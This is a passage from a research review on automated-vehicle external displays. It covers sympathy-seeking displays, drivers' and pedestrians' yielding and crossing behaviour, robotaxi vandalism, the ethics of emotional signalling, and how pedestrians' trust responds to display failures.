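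Participants treated an AV without a display no differently from a human-driven car, contrary to the doctoral plan's prediction. The displays elicited sympathy and encouraged people to yield. They worked better when they signalled that the situation was urgent or that the vehicle had been waiting a long time. This fits the crossing game, where sympathy has more effect when the vehicle has more to lose.

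An urgent message also gives drivers information, though, and they may yield because of that information, as they would for someone hurrying to hospital, without feeling anything for the car. Designers could separate the effects of sympathy and information by comparing a sad face with plain text stating how long the vehicle has waited.

Respondents who refused to yield tended to justify it by saying that they had priority. Sympathy may therefore have little effect where the rules are clear, and more where they are loose. The survey also measured only what people chose while watching a video, where letting a car in did not delay them. On the way to work, they would lose a few seconds every time.

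These findings are about drivers and may not carry over to pedestrians. A driver who lets an AV in loses a little time but stays warm and dry, whereas a pedestrian who gives way may have to wait in the rain. The pedestrian is also much more vulnerable than the vehicle whose signals are meant to win sympathy.

### What happened at a real bottleneck

Drivers behaved less generously when they met a car on a test track. The 24-driver narrow-gap trial that helped to test the SPAT scale also recorded who went first. Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues hid the AV's driver under a car-seat costume (*A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*, 2023).

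| AV's display and driving style | Participant went first | Participant waited |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down, defensive | 64 of 72 | 8 of 72 |
| Display off, neutral | 32 of 72 | 40 of 72 |
| Speeding up, assertive | 19 of 72 | 53 of 72 |

When the AV offered to give way, drivers nearly always accepted. They thought better of it for this, but it did not get through the gap any sooner as a result. The assertive AV got priority almost three times out of four, and drivers did not rate it as significantly less prosocial than the AV with its display off. At least in a situation without clear rules, an AV can apparently claim priority without seeming rude.

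Some drivers tested the car instead, and eight of the 23 explanations that participants gave for going first against the assertive AV were about wanting to see what it could do. Twice, the hidden driver had to reverse because a participant changed their mind and insisted on going through. Afterwards, 11 of the 24 participants said that an AV should always be passive in unclear situations, while 13 wanted it to adapt to the people around it. One argued that AVs should insist on their rights so that people would be less likely to take advantage of them.

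In *Social Interaction Between Road Users and Automated Vehicles*, a thesis published as a book, Sahin Ippoliti (2025) argues more broadly that designers should treat AVs as social agents, because traffic depends on informal interaction as well as rules, and an AV that can't interact informally will be less usable and less successful. The bottleneck trial supports a modest version of this view, since its AV came across as considerate without a face or polite words.

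### Eggs, cones and fire

People have also attacked robotaxis on public streets. They set several Waymo cars on fire during unrest in Los Angeles in June 2025. In Denver, one man has egged Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he pulls his car in front of a Waymo and surrounds it with traffic cones, which its software treats as a no-go zone, before throwing eggs. The eggings have cost Waymo about $2,000 in total.

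His motive is unknown. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) notes that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing service, so he may see Waymo as a threat to his income. Prosecutors declined to charge him because they had found no damage, though they said they were looking for another legal way to stop him. In the pizza game, a police officer deterred people because they risked losing something by stepping out, whereas the man in Denver has so far faced no penalty.

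Vandalism can also endanger passengers. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandalism in San Francisco left someone inside a Waymo helpless and in grave danger.

These attacks are rare compared with the distance the cars cover. In *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Stumpf reports more than 270 million driverless miles so far and about 4 million more each week. But news reports are a poor guide to everyday exploitation, because a pedestrian who steps out knowing that a Waymo will stop is unlikely to make the news, even if this happens thousands of times a day.

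Whether an expressive display would help probably depends on why someone is blocking the car. A pedestrian in a hurry might respond to a sign that the vehicle has been waiting a long time. Someone who is just curious, like the drivers at the bottleneck, might lose interest if the car explained what it was doing, or might try again to see the display change. A teenager who blocks the car for fun might find angry eyes rewarding, as two of the Sydney participants feared.

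A sad or frightened face seems least likely to work on someone with a grievance against the company, and it would not remove the cones. It might even encourage an attacker by showing that the attack had worked. It would not help a trapped passenger, who needs the car to call for help and leave. These are guesses, because the volunteers in the experiments had no known grudge against the vehicles.

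### Is it manipulative to ask for sympathy?

A car's simulated emotions are more troubling when they lead people to treat it better. Someone who gives way out of pity acts on the false belief that the car has feelings, which its designers encouraged for the company's gain. On this view, the display is manipulative even if yielding delays the person by only a few seconds. It also exploits the people who feel pity most easily, while those who feel none go first.

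The usual reply is that sympathy in traffic is directed at people. Drivers ask for favours with a smile or a pleading look, and few people would call this manipulation. An AV's passenger can't do this if nobody looks for a person in the back seat, so the display passes on a request the passenger might have made. One participant in the bottleneck trial liked the idea of displaying human needs, such as those of a pregnant passenger or someone running late.

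This reply works only if the request is true. A late passenger justifies the request, but an empty car on its way to a depot has no such justification. If companies could show "urgent" whenever they liked, they would have an incentive to show it all the time, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Passengers would also have to consent, since few pregnant women would want a taxi to display their pregnancy to everyone on the street.

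Designers may be able to keep displays honest without making them much less effective. The displays in *Please, Go Ahead!* worked best when they signalled urgency or a long wait, and a company can make sure that either signal is true before showing it. A bystander can check a count of the minutes a vehicle has been waiting, and the count gives people a reason to yield without implying that the car has feelings.

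## Do displays change when people cross, or does the vehicle's motion decide?

People decide whether to cross mostly from a vehicle's motion, but a display can change when they set off. In an experiment with a real van, pedestrians started about a second sooner when a light band pulsed to show that the van was yielding. In a simulator in Leeds, a similar light made a difference only where there was no zebra crossing. There is no good evidence yet that eyes or a smile do this better than a plain light.

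### The case against displays

Sceptics doubt that a driverless car needs a display to replace the driver's signals, because pedestrians seem to manage without those signals today. Observers in Leeds, Munich and Athens saw few gestures, flashes or honks. Lee and colleagues questioned some of the pedestrians afterwards and found that they were more likely to have used the vehicle's behaviour than cues from the driver.

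De Winter and Dodou (2022) survey the debate in *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* They point out that pedestrians often can't see a driver anyway, because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen. They also cite Moore and colleagues (2019), who found that people hardly changed how they walked when the driver's seat was empty.

Pedestrians can overlook displays too. Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tested a light strip on a vehicle in busy city traffic, and many pedestrians didn't notice it. Shutko and colleagues (2018), also studying real traffic, found that people glanced at the vehicle no more often when it had a display. Most eHMI experiments take place online or in virtual reality, where participants have little else to look at, so the results probably overestimate how many people would see the signal in traffic.

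The number of designs is also a reason for doubt. Researchers had counted 70 concepts by mid-2019, with no agreement on colour, text, or whether a display should give instructions. De Winter and Dodou raise the possibility that this work reflects designers' creativity more than a real problem.

### What the sceptics miss

Lee and colleagues observed ordinary urban roads, but people seem to behave differently in slower places. Uttley, Lee and Madigan observed 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park (*Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, 2020). According to de Winter and Dodou, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of them. When they did not look, the driver was more likely to slow down without stopping. Uttley and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to make a clear decision. Drivers may also slow down as a precaution when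 someone seems not to have noticed them.

Eye contact also seems to matter only at certain moments. Onkhar and colleagues (2022) showed people online videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key whenever they thought it was safe to cross. Eye contact made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It had no effect while the car was far away, and people did not want to cross in front of a car that was pulling away, whether or not the driver made eye contact. A study that averages over the whole approach could miss such a brief effect.

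Motion can mislead people as well. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 crashes at European junctions, 20 involving pedestrians and 36 involving cyclists. In 36 of the 56 crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them. A display might prevent some of these crashes, but so would a vehicle that reliably detected people and braked for them, which weakens the argument for displays.

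One of De Winter and Dodou's replies is that an AV's display can announce a stop before the car's movement shows it, because the software plans the stop before the brakes engage. They call this "superhuman performance", since a human driver has no signal for "I am about to slow down".

### What pedestrians can see when a car brakes

Some arithmetic shows how much an early signal could add. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) brakes at a steady 3 m/s² until it stops. The time and distance it needs are

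time = speed / braking rate = 13.9 / 3 ≈ 4.6 seconds

distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 13.9² / 6 ≈ 32 metres

The table compares this car with one that does not brake. Distances are to the point where the braking car will stop.

| Time since braking began | Speed of braking car | Distance left, braking | Distance left, not braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50 km/h | 32 m | 32 m |
| 1 second | 39 km/h | 20 m | 18 m |
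| 2 seconds | 28 km/h | 10 m | 4 m |
| 3 seconds | 18 km/h | 4 m | Already past |

After one second, the braking car is still doing 39 km/h and is only 1.5 metres further back than it would have been without braking. A pedestrian at the kerb sees it almost head-on and can hardly tell whether it is braking. A second later the difference is obvious. A light that comes on when braking starts can therefore signal the braking a second or so before the car's motion makes it clear.

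A display that changes before the car brakes can add more. De Clercq and colleagues (2019) tested four displays in virtual reality: a smile, a moving light strip, the word "WALK" and a brake light on the front of the car. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The car began braking 35 metres from them, and the display changed to its yielding state when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away. All four displays made people feel safe to cross sooner than no display did, and the gain was biggest when the display changed at 50 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 15 metres between that point and the start of braking in about 1.1 seconds.

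Braking sooner is an alternative to a light signal, but a car that starts sooner can brake more gently, and gentle braking is harder to see. At 2 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 48 metres to stop and is still doing 43 km/h after one second. In a virtual reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues (2020), pedestrians preferred early braking but took longer to recognise that the car was yielding. Unlike a light, early braking also delays passengers.

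People watching a car brake from 50 km/h did respond to a display, though later than calculation would suggest. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed 23 people in their twenties videos of a car that braked gently, braked hard, or started gently and braked hard at the end. In half the videos, a screen above the grille showed "please cross" in green Chinese characters. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed.

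The text made a significant difference only from about three seconds before the car stopped, or two seconds when it braked hard. Participants said the text was difficult to read while the car was moving, which suggests a signal meant to work in the first second needs to be simpler. The text helped slightly more when the car braked gently at first and hard at the end than when it braked hard throughout. Participants explained that the car had seemed to be yielding but then kept up enough speed to make them doubt it. With the text, they also remained more willing to cross after the car had stopped, perhaps because a stationary car can set off again. However, the car stopped in every video, so participants never had to judge whether it would.

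### A real van with a pulsing light

The best evidence that a display changes what people do comes from a test track in Braunschweig. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, had 43 people cross a road in front of a Mercedes van whose driver sat behind blacked-out windows. The van approached at 30 km/h and did not have to give way. It braked either gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres. A cyan light band under its windscreen was off, steadily lit to show that the van was driving itself, or pulsing to show that it would yield. The pulsing began at 27.5 metres even when the van did not brake until 20 metres.

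People set off 1.52 seconds after the vehicle began braking when its light pulsed, compared with 2.50 seconds with no light and 2.66 seconds with a steady one. The steady light was no better than none and made the encounter less pleasant, at 5.09 out of 9 against 6.53, probably because people who had learned that the light could pulse were waiting for it to do so.

Late braking appeared to bring people onto the road about a second sooner than early braking, mostly because the researchers timed them from the start of braking, which came 0.9 seconds later for the late-braking van. In the table, both times start at the 27.5-metre mark. The table also gives the van's speed when the average participant set off, calculated from the planned braking rates.

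| Light band | Braking | Start after braking began | Start after the 27.5 m mark | Van's speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Early | 3.06 s | 3.06 s | 11 km/h |
| Off | Late | 1.94 s | 2.84 s | 11 km/h |
| Pulsing | Early | 1.96 s | 1.96 s | 18 km/h |
| Pulsing | Late | 1.08 s | 1.98 s | 19 km/h |

Without a light, people waited until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, regardless of how it braked. Sceptics would predict this if people judge by motion. With the pulsing light, people set off about two seconds after the pulsing began, again regardless of how the van braked, while it was still doing 18 or 19 km/h. The light seems to have replaced the van's speed as their cue. Seven people set off before the late-braking van had started to slow, and it is unclear what they would have done if it had not stopped.

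The experiment's design favoured the light. The researchers explained beforehand what the light meant, told participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding, and had them wear ear muffs so that they could not hear the electric motor slowing the van. On a real street, people would have more cues and less reason to hurry, so a second may be close to the most time such a light can save.

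With the light pulsing, people still trusted the van more when it braked early (5.84 out of 7) than when it braked late (5.23). The paper's abstract also reports that people found the pulsing light more trustworthy than no light, but the difference was not significant in the pairwise test. People did trust the pulsing light more than the steady one, and they felt safer crossing with it than with a steady light or no light.

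### Zebra crossings and creeping cars

Pedestrians who already know that they have priority may gain nothing from a display. In *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 38 people in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Participants stood at a junction of two single-lane streets, half the time with a zebra crossing in front of them. An AV stopped at the junction and then either drove on or yielded. When it yielded, it crept forward for four seconds at no more than 5 km/h and stopped again. In half of the yielding trials, a cyan light pulsed around its windscreen while it crept. Nobody had told the participants what the light meant.

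The vehicle's behaviour mattered most. People crossed ahead of it in 77% of trials when it yielded and 26% when it did not. The zebra crossing had the next largest effect. When the vehicle yielded, people started crossing an average of 6.08 seconds into the trial with a zebra crossing and 8.93 seconds without one. The light brought the average start forward from 7.81 to 7.21 seconds, and this gain came from the trials without a zebra crossing.

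The zebra could also make people overconfident. In the trials where the vehicle did not yield, 33% of people crossed while it was still braking for the junction when there was a zebra, compared with 11% when there wasn't. At the time, drivers in Britain had to give way only once a pedestrian had stepped onto the zebra, so some people may have stepped out to claim their right of way.

In interviews with 31 participants, 18 said they had judged by the vehicle's speed and only six mentioned the light. Ten did not know what the light meant, nine thought the vehicle was yielding, and ten thought it was telling them to go. Waymo has met the same ambiguity with its yielding icon. In a later questionnaire, about half of the participants said the light had influenced them, and they started sooner when it was on. The others started at about the same time with or without it. The average gain of 0.6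 seconds therefore combines a larger gain for some people with little or no gain for the rest.

Creeping is ambiguous because a car moving forward at walking pace might be giving way or about to set off. Of the three people who mentioned the creeping when explaining their decisions, two said it made them more likely to cross and one said it made them hesitate. Without a zebra crossing, more people crossed during the creeping phase if the light was on, so the light helped to clarify what the movement meant.

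### Eyes that show where a vehicle is looking

Eyes can also signal a vehicle's intent, and the best-known example is the University of Tokyo's cart. *Can Eyes on a Car Reduce Traffic Accidents?* (Chang, Toda and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment. *i-EyFuze* (Sejima, 2026) cites it as evidence that a vehicle's gaze can reduce pedestrians' errors in deciding whether to cross.

Pedestrians can mistakenly step out in front of a vehicle that will not stop or wait for one that will. Eyes on the vehicle could help with both errors if they turn towards a pedestrian when the vehicle is going to stop and stay turned away when it isn't. A light that switches on and off at the same moments could also help, but the Tokyo experiment did not include one.

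Field results have been less encouraging. Members of the same group tested a car with gazing eyes, and Sejima reports that pedestrians tended to rely on turn signals instead of the eyes.

The group has since compared eyes with a light on a vehicle that really drove itself, in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people crossed in front of the vehicle in a closed-off area. It travelled at up to 20 km/h and either stopped or drove past. On some runs it had animated eyes on a screen, which looked at the pedestrian if the vehicle was going to stop and away if it was not. On others it had a light strip that turned green or red, or no display.

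The researchers mainly tested whether AI models could stand in for human participants. They gave a model a profile of each of the 20 people and videos of the same crossings. In their statistical test, display type had no significant effect on crossing times, but half of the data came from the simulated participants. The simulated and human participants also differed significantly when the vehicle with eyes stopped, which is the most important case for judging the eyes. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the eyes or the strip affected when people crossed.

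The interviews with the human participants are more informative:

- Eighteen of the 20 thought the eyes showed that the vehicle was aware of them. The other two thought the eyes showed where it would drive next, so a gaze meant to reassure them could have looked like a warning.
- Three were unsure whether the green light was addressed to them or to the vehicle.
- Strong sunlight washed out the light strip, which left people uncertain.
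- Three preferred the strip because it was more direct, and two preferred the eyes because they conveyed more emotional intent.

Sejima's own display is a hemispherical screen showing a pupil with a grey silhouette of the pedestrian laid over it like a reflection, so that people can see that the vehicle has detected them in particular. Thirty students compared this version, the pupil alone and the silhouette alone in pairs, choosing the one that made them feel more recognised. They chose the combined version in 40 of the 90 comparisons, the pupil in 34 and the silhouette in 16. They preferred the combined version to the pupil by only 17 votes to 13, which could easily be chance.

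Students also rated the combined version best overall on questions that included trust and whether they thought about crossing. But the eye appeared only after the small test vehicle had stopped, so it could not have helped anyone to cross before the vehicle's motion showed that it was yielding. The students also did not see a vehicle with a plain light or a blank screen for comparison.

### Where a display can make a difference

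Displays help most when the vehicle's motion leaves pedestrians in doubt. Pedestrians crossed earlier when the vehicle showed a light in Braunschweig, where the van did not have to give way, and in Leeds, where the vehicle moved slowly towards people who had no marked crossing. In Tian and colleagues' videos, the text helped slightly more when the braking was ambiguous than when it was hard throughout. At a zebra crossing, where priority was clear, the light had no measurable effect.

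Shared spaces should therefore suit displays well. Nothing there settles who goes first, and vehicles move so slowly that their braking is hard to see. A pod at 7 km/h can lose only 7 km/h before it stops, whereas the car in the braking example lost 11 km/h in the first second. People in shared spaces are also close enough to read a display, and they look at drivers more often than Lee and colleagues' results would suggest. However, none of these crossing experiments took place in a busy shared space, and a slow pod can often resolve the doubt about who goes first by stopping a little further away.

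The time saved is also small for any one pedestrian. Saving a second makes more difference for the vehicle, which has to wait for each person to start and finish crossing. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, what the light showed didn't affect how long people took to walk across, so they saved time only by starting sooner. On streets with several lanes, that gain may disappear because pedestrians also have to check what the other vehicles are doing.

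### Do expressive displays beat a plain light?

Only a few studies have compared an expressive display with a plain light. In De Clercq and colleagues' study, a smile and a light strip both did better than no display, but that doesn't show that the smile did better than the strip. Gui and colleagues' test of crossing times mixes people with AI models. In the French survey that compared Alfy with a set of lights, the virtual driver's smile and gestures made no significant difference to how people said they would cross. The study in the Sydney pedestrian zone tested atmosphere rather than emotion, and none of the added displays made people feel safer than the plain light band did.

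This is not surprising if people decide when to cross based on information. To start sooner, a pedestrian needs to know that the vehicle will stop, and a pulsing light can convey that as well as a face can. A smile may even be worse, since people in *Ghost on the Windshield* were less sure what to do when a face smiled than when it nodded. Many emotional and prosocial signals, such as the happy eyes and the "You're welcome" message, also come too late to affect the crossing.

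People seeing a signal for the first time may understand eyes more easily than a pulsing light. Ten of the 31 people interviewed in Leeds could not say what the light meant, whereas 18 of the 20 people in Gui and colleagues' study understood that the eyes showed awareness. But a driver who has seen a pedestrian may still drive on, so knowing that a vehicle is aware of you is less useful than knowing that it will stop.

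Researchers could test whether eyes are easier to understand than a pulsing light by showing each to a different group, without explanation, on vehicles that brake identically and sometimes don't stop. Comparing the groups at the first crossing would show whether eyes are easier to understand at first, and comparing them again at the tenth would show whether any advantage lasts once people have learned what the light means.

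## How do pedestrians feel when a signal fails, and does trust recover?

Pedestrians trust an AV less, and feel less safe near it, when its display gives a wrong signal. After a single failure, trust seems to return within a few normal encounters, and in one small experiment it returned at the next encounter. After repeated failures, trust fell below its starting level. These results come from studies of lights and icons that show what a vehicle will do, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would feel if a car displaying a smile failed to stop.

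### Four ways for a signal to fail

| Failure | Example | Would the pedestrian notice? |
|---|---|---|
| No signal when one is due | A car stops for someone, but its yielding light stays off | Only if they know that the light should have come on |
| Signal contradicts the motion | The light means that the car will yield, but the car drives on | Usually, once the car fails to slow down |
| Signal read wrongly | Someone takes a light that means "braking" to mean "after you" | Often not, because the signal seems clear to them |
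| Signal taken by the wrong person | A car signals to one pedestrian, and another on the opposite kerb responds | Perhaps not until the car moves off |

The first two are faults in the vehicle. The other two can happen even when everything works as designed. Any of the four can be harmless, if the pedestrian waits unnecessarily, or dangerous, if they step out when they should not.

People can also suspect a failure where there is none. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested a display called PaveFlow that projects an AV's intended path onto the ground. Without the display, changes in the vehicles' movement made three participants anxious, and some people mistook a vehicle stopping to give way for one that had broken down. Trust was higher with the projections but still dipped whenever a vehicle changed what it was doing, because nine participants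 found the new projection hard to read quickly.

Even an accurate signal can mislead people. Eisele, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, showed people videos of an approaching AV whose light meant either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you". Participants repeatedly took the braking light to mean that the car would yield, although a car may brake for other reasons, such as a bend. Their user experience ratings did not differ between the two lights, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

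Cases where a pedestrian mistakes a signal for one meant for them are harder to study, because an experiment needs at least two pedestrians. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), a review of encounters that involve several vehicles or people, draws on work about how an AV can address the right person. The two failure experiments with the most detailed results had one pedestrian and one car, so they did not test how it feels to discover that a signal was for someone else.

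### One wrong signal in twelve

In Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz's *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (2019), 18 people in virtual reality walked along a pavement until a waste container forced them towards the road. A driverless car then appeared 39 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h. A display on its front showed a green figure to mean it would stop or a yellow hand to mean it would not. Each person did this 12 times, and after each encounter they rated how safe they had felt, how much they trusted the display and how confident they were in the vehicle, on scales from 1 to 5.

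The display was wrong in the ninth encounter for nine participants, half of the total. Some saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and the others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

All nine waited, and seven hesitated visibly. Those who saw the green figure must have relied on the car's motion, while those who saw the yellow hand told the experimenter they had waited because of the hand. People apparently waited if either cue gave them a reason to. This rule is sensible, but easier to follow with only one car on an otherwise empty street.

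All three ratings dropped sharply in the ninth encounter and recovered in the tenth. Confidence in the vehicle fell even though only the display had gone wrong. Holländer and colleagues conclude that people do not separate a part of the system from the whole. But a pedestrian at the kerb cannot tell whether the fault lies in the display or in the software that plans the braking, so it is reasonable to doubt both.

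The paper's statistical test does not support its conclusion that one malfunction does severe harm. The test compares the two groups over all 12 encounters and finds significant differences in perceived safety and confidence. But the group that saw the wrong signal felt safer on average (4.31 against 3.88) and more confident (4.01 against 3.56). Eleven of its 12 encounters were normal, so the difference probably reflects which people happened to be in each group. The evidence for harm is the sudden drop in nine people's ratings in the ninth encounter, which is suggestive but limited.

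Afterwards, 16 of the 18 participants said that the car had behaved as they expected, including seven of the nine who had seen the wrong signal. Holländer and colleagues suspect overtrust, since people tend to assume that a system will work properly. Participants may also have judged the car by its general behaviour, which was normal in 11 of 12 encounters, or blamed the display rather than the car.

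### Six wrong signals in a car park

Repeated failures damaged trust more in Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues' *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (2022). At Chemnitz University of Technology, 36 people watched videos of a BMW i3 approaching through a car park at 15 km/h and imagined they were about to walk across an empty parking space in front of them. The car either drove straight past, leaving the space free, or turned into it and would have to stop for them.

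The researchers added a cyan light bar to the windscreen. A steady light meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would yield. This allowed two kinds of failure:

- The light swept, but the car drove straight past. This was confusing but harmless, because the car never entered the space.
- The light stayed steady, but the car turned into the space. This was dangerous, because the car was heading for the pedestrian's path without any sign that it would yield.

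Participants first rated the display after the researchers had explained it. They then had six practice trials and 18 further trials in which the signals were always right, and rated it again. In the last 18 trials, six signals were wrong, three of each kind. Nobody had warned participants that the display could fail. These are their average ratings:

| Rating | At the start | After correct signals only | After the block with six failures |
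|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (-2 to +2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction (-2 to +2) | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Feeling safe (1 to 7) | not asked | 5.69 | 4.22 |
| Vigilance towards the display (0 to 100) | not asked | 88 | 91 |

The failures erased the trust people had gained from the correct signals and left the final rating significantly below the first. Ratings of how safe people felt fell even further, by about a point and a half. Usefulness and satisfaction ratings also fell, though not significantly below their starting levels. On average, people still thought the display was useful after a block in which a third of its signals had been wrong.

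Participants' trust ratings also varied more after the failures. The standard deviation rose from 0.81 at the start to 1.39 at the end, so although trust fell by 1.28 points on average, some people lost much more than others.

Part of the loss of trust may have little to do with the novel light. The car's ordinary turn signal came on together with the sweeping light, so when the light swept wrongly, the car also indicated a turn that it did not make. When the light wrongly stayed steady, the car apparently turned without indicating. Drivers who do either already annoy pedestrians, so an AV with no extra display might also have lost trust.

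It is also unclear from the study which kind of failure lowered the ratings, because every participant saw both. Hensch and colleagues suspect that the dangerous kind caused most of the drop, and they recommend testing the two on separate groups. No group saw only correct signals, so tiredness cannot be ruled out, but it is an unlikely explanation for so large a drop when ratings had been rising until then.

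### Younger and older pedestrians

Nineteen of the participants were aged 18 to 40 and 17 were 65 or older. Over the whole study, the older group trusted the display more (5.17 against 4.29), felt safer (5.44 against 4.53) and found it more useful (1.37 against 0.88). The older group was no keener on technology in general and no more inclined to trust it, so neither trait explains the difference.

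After the failures, younger participants' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction fell more steeply than older participants' ratings. The two groups' declines in trust and in feeling safe did not differ significantly. Older participants therefore ended with more trust mainly because they had more throughout, and the data do not establish that they lost it more slowly.

Hensch and colleagues see a tendency to over-rely on the display in the older group, and cite an earlier study of an automated decision aid in which older users adjusted their trust less after failures. They suggest that older people may have more trouble tracking how often a system has been wrong, especially when they rate it only once after 18 trials, but this is a guess because they did not test participants' memory. The age difference matters whatever its cause, because older pedestrians take longer to react and to get out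 of the way, and a car that turns towards them without warning leaves little time for either.

### How quickly does trust come back?

Hensch and colleagues stopped measuring after the failures, so their study does not show whether trust recovered. Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021) continued for longer in *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, which examined whether a display of the vehicle's intent helps people trust it appropriately and cross safely. A single malfunction lowered participants' trust only temporarily. The researchers concluded that people keep revising their trust as they encounter the system.

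Eisele and colleagues measured trust and crossing separately and found that trust declined sharply after an AV failed to yield. In later trials, people soon went back to crossing as they had before, but their trust took longer to recover. One explanation is that the decision to cross depends on whether the car will stop now, which people can judge from its motion and light, while their trust ratings also reflect the earlier failure.

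The lights in that experiment were accurate, staying dark when the AV failed to yield. In both versions, the unlit signal drew participants' attention to the failure. The car's failure to yield therefore seems to have lowered trust despite the accurate display. To keep pedestrians' trust, an operator has to make the vehicle yield when people reasonably expect it to, whatever its display shows.

The recovery in Holländer and colleagues' experiment, within a single encounter, looks too fast. Suppose a pedestrian who knows nothing about a display estimates its reliability with a standard rule:

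estimated reliability = (correct signals + 1) / (all signals + 2)

After eight correct signals, the estimate is 9/10, or 90%. The failure in the ninth encounter lowers it to 9/11, or 82%, and a correct signal in the tenth raises it only to 10/12, or 83%. Returning to 90% would take nine correct signals after the failure, but the participants saw only three.

A pedestrian with long experience of reliable displays would recover trust sooner, but would also have lost little of it. A steep drop followed by an instant recovery fits neither case. The safety question was about the encounter participants had just had, so they may have rated only that. If so, the ratings show that people were relieved when the display worked again, but little about how far they would rely on it a week later.

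Holländer and colleagues cite earlier automation research by Itoh and colleagues, in which trust recovered quickly after isolated errors but not after continuous ones. People who experienced more isolated errors also seemed to become less sensitive to them. This would be a problem on the street, where pedestrians used to wrong signals may no longer treat one as a warning.

Participants in laboratory studies also meet AVs again within minutes and cannot avoid them. A pedestrian frightened by a robotaxi may not meet another for weeks, or may let every one they see pass before crossing. Trust could therefore recover more slowly on real streets, particularly in cities with few AVs, because pedestrians would miss some of the normal encounters that restored it in the experiments.

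### Is a wrong signal worse than none?

A car without a display indicates what it will do only through its motion. A yielding light adds an explicit signal that the car will give way, so pedestrians might be more upset if it then fails to yield than if it had never signalled. Researchers have measured only some of the several possible reasons for this.

| Reaction | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
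| Feeling endangered | Measured | Lower ratings of safety after wrong signals in both experiments |
| Watching the display more closely | Measured, with one question | Small rise in vigilance in the car park study |
| Surprise | Inferred | Hesitation, and failures that nobody had announced |
| Feeling that the car broke a promise | Conjecture | Would fit trust falling below its starting level |
| Feeling mocked | Conjecture | No measurement in either experiment |

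Feeling endangered is the best-supported reaction to a failed signal, but in Hensch and colleagues' dangerous condition, the car was about to enter the space that participants wanted to cross. They may have felt unsafe because of the car and not because its light was wrong. To separate the two, researchers would need to test the same turn by a car with no light.

Pedestrians who do not expect these systems to fail are likely to be surprised when they do. In a virtual reality experiment on multi-lane streets, reported in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), 82.5% of participants were unconcerned about AVs malfunctioning or interfering with human drivers, but only 36% fully trusted how AVs behave and interact on the road. A faulty display would therefore be likely to surprise many people who did not fully trust AVs.

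Pedestrians could plausibly see a failed signal as a broken promise, because a deliberate signal seems to commit the sender, while a car may slow down for many reasons. A pedestrian who trusted a green figure can also blame the company that put it there, rather than themselves, as they might after misjudging a car's speed. Neither experiment measured whether participants felt deceived or angry.

There is little evidence on how pedestrians feel when a signal fails. Holländer and colleagues asked participants how they had felt about interacting with the vehicle. Seven of the 18 said they felt safe and good, and four reported feeling negatively biased, insecure or anxious. The researchers did not separate these answers by group, so these four may never have seen a wrong signal. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that a malfunction can cause negative emotions in pedestrians who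 notice it, but do not specify which emotions.

The experiments also don't compare a car whose display fails with a car that has no display, which would answer the question directly. The initial ratings in the car park study are the closest substitute, and they show only that people trusted a failing display less than one they had not yet seen in action. People may also react badly when a display gives no signal after they have learned to expect one, as the unpopular steady light on the Braunschweig van suggests.

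### When a smile or a thank-you fails

A smile that means "I am stopping for you", like the one on Semcon's car, shows the car's intent, so the experiments on icons and lights should apply to it fairly directly. A car that smiled and then drove on would probably lose pedestrians' trust and make them feel unsafe. It is less certain whether a smile would make the loss of trust worse than an icon or light would.

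A failed signal may damage trust more if it is a smile than if it is a neutral icon, because people infer goodwill from a smile. A smiling car that nearly hits someone has failed to stop and has also misled them by seeming friendly. A participant in the robotic tail study made a similar point when they compared a mismatched signal to a liar's body language. Pedestrians may also be more likely to feel mocked, since a face that smiles at a frightened person looks cruel in a way that a green icon does not.

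The opposite argument is that people forgive likeable things more readily. Someone who finds the car charming may put the failure down to clumsiness. That would be good for the operator but bad for the pedestrian, who would keep trusting a faulty car. Either argument could be right, and the same person might forgive a harmless mix-up but not a near miss.

Smiles may also fail more often because pedestrians misread them. In De Clercq and colleagues' *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2019), people had to learn what the smile meant, but not what the text meant. A pedestrian who misunderstands a smile is likely to think the car failed to do what it signaled, even if it behaved as designed.

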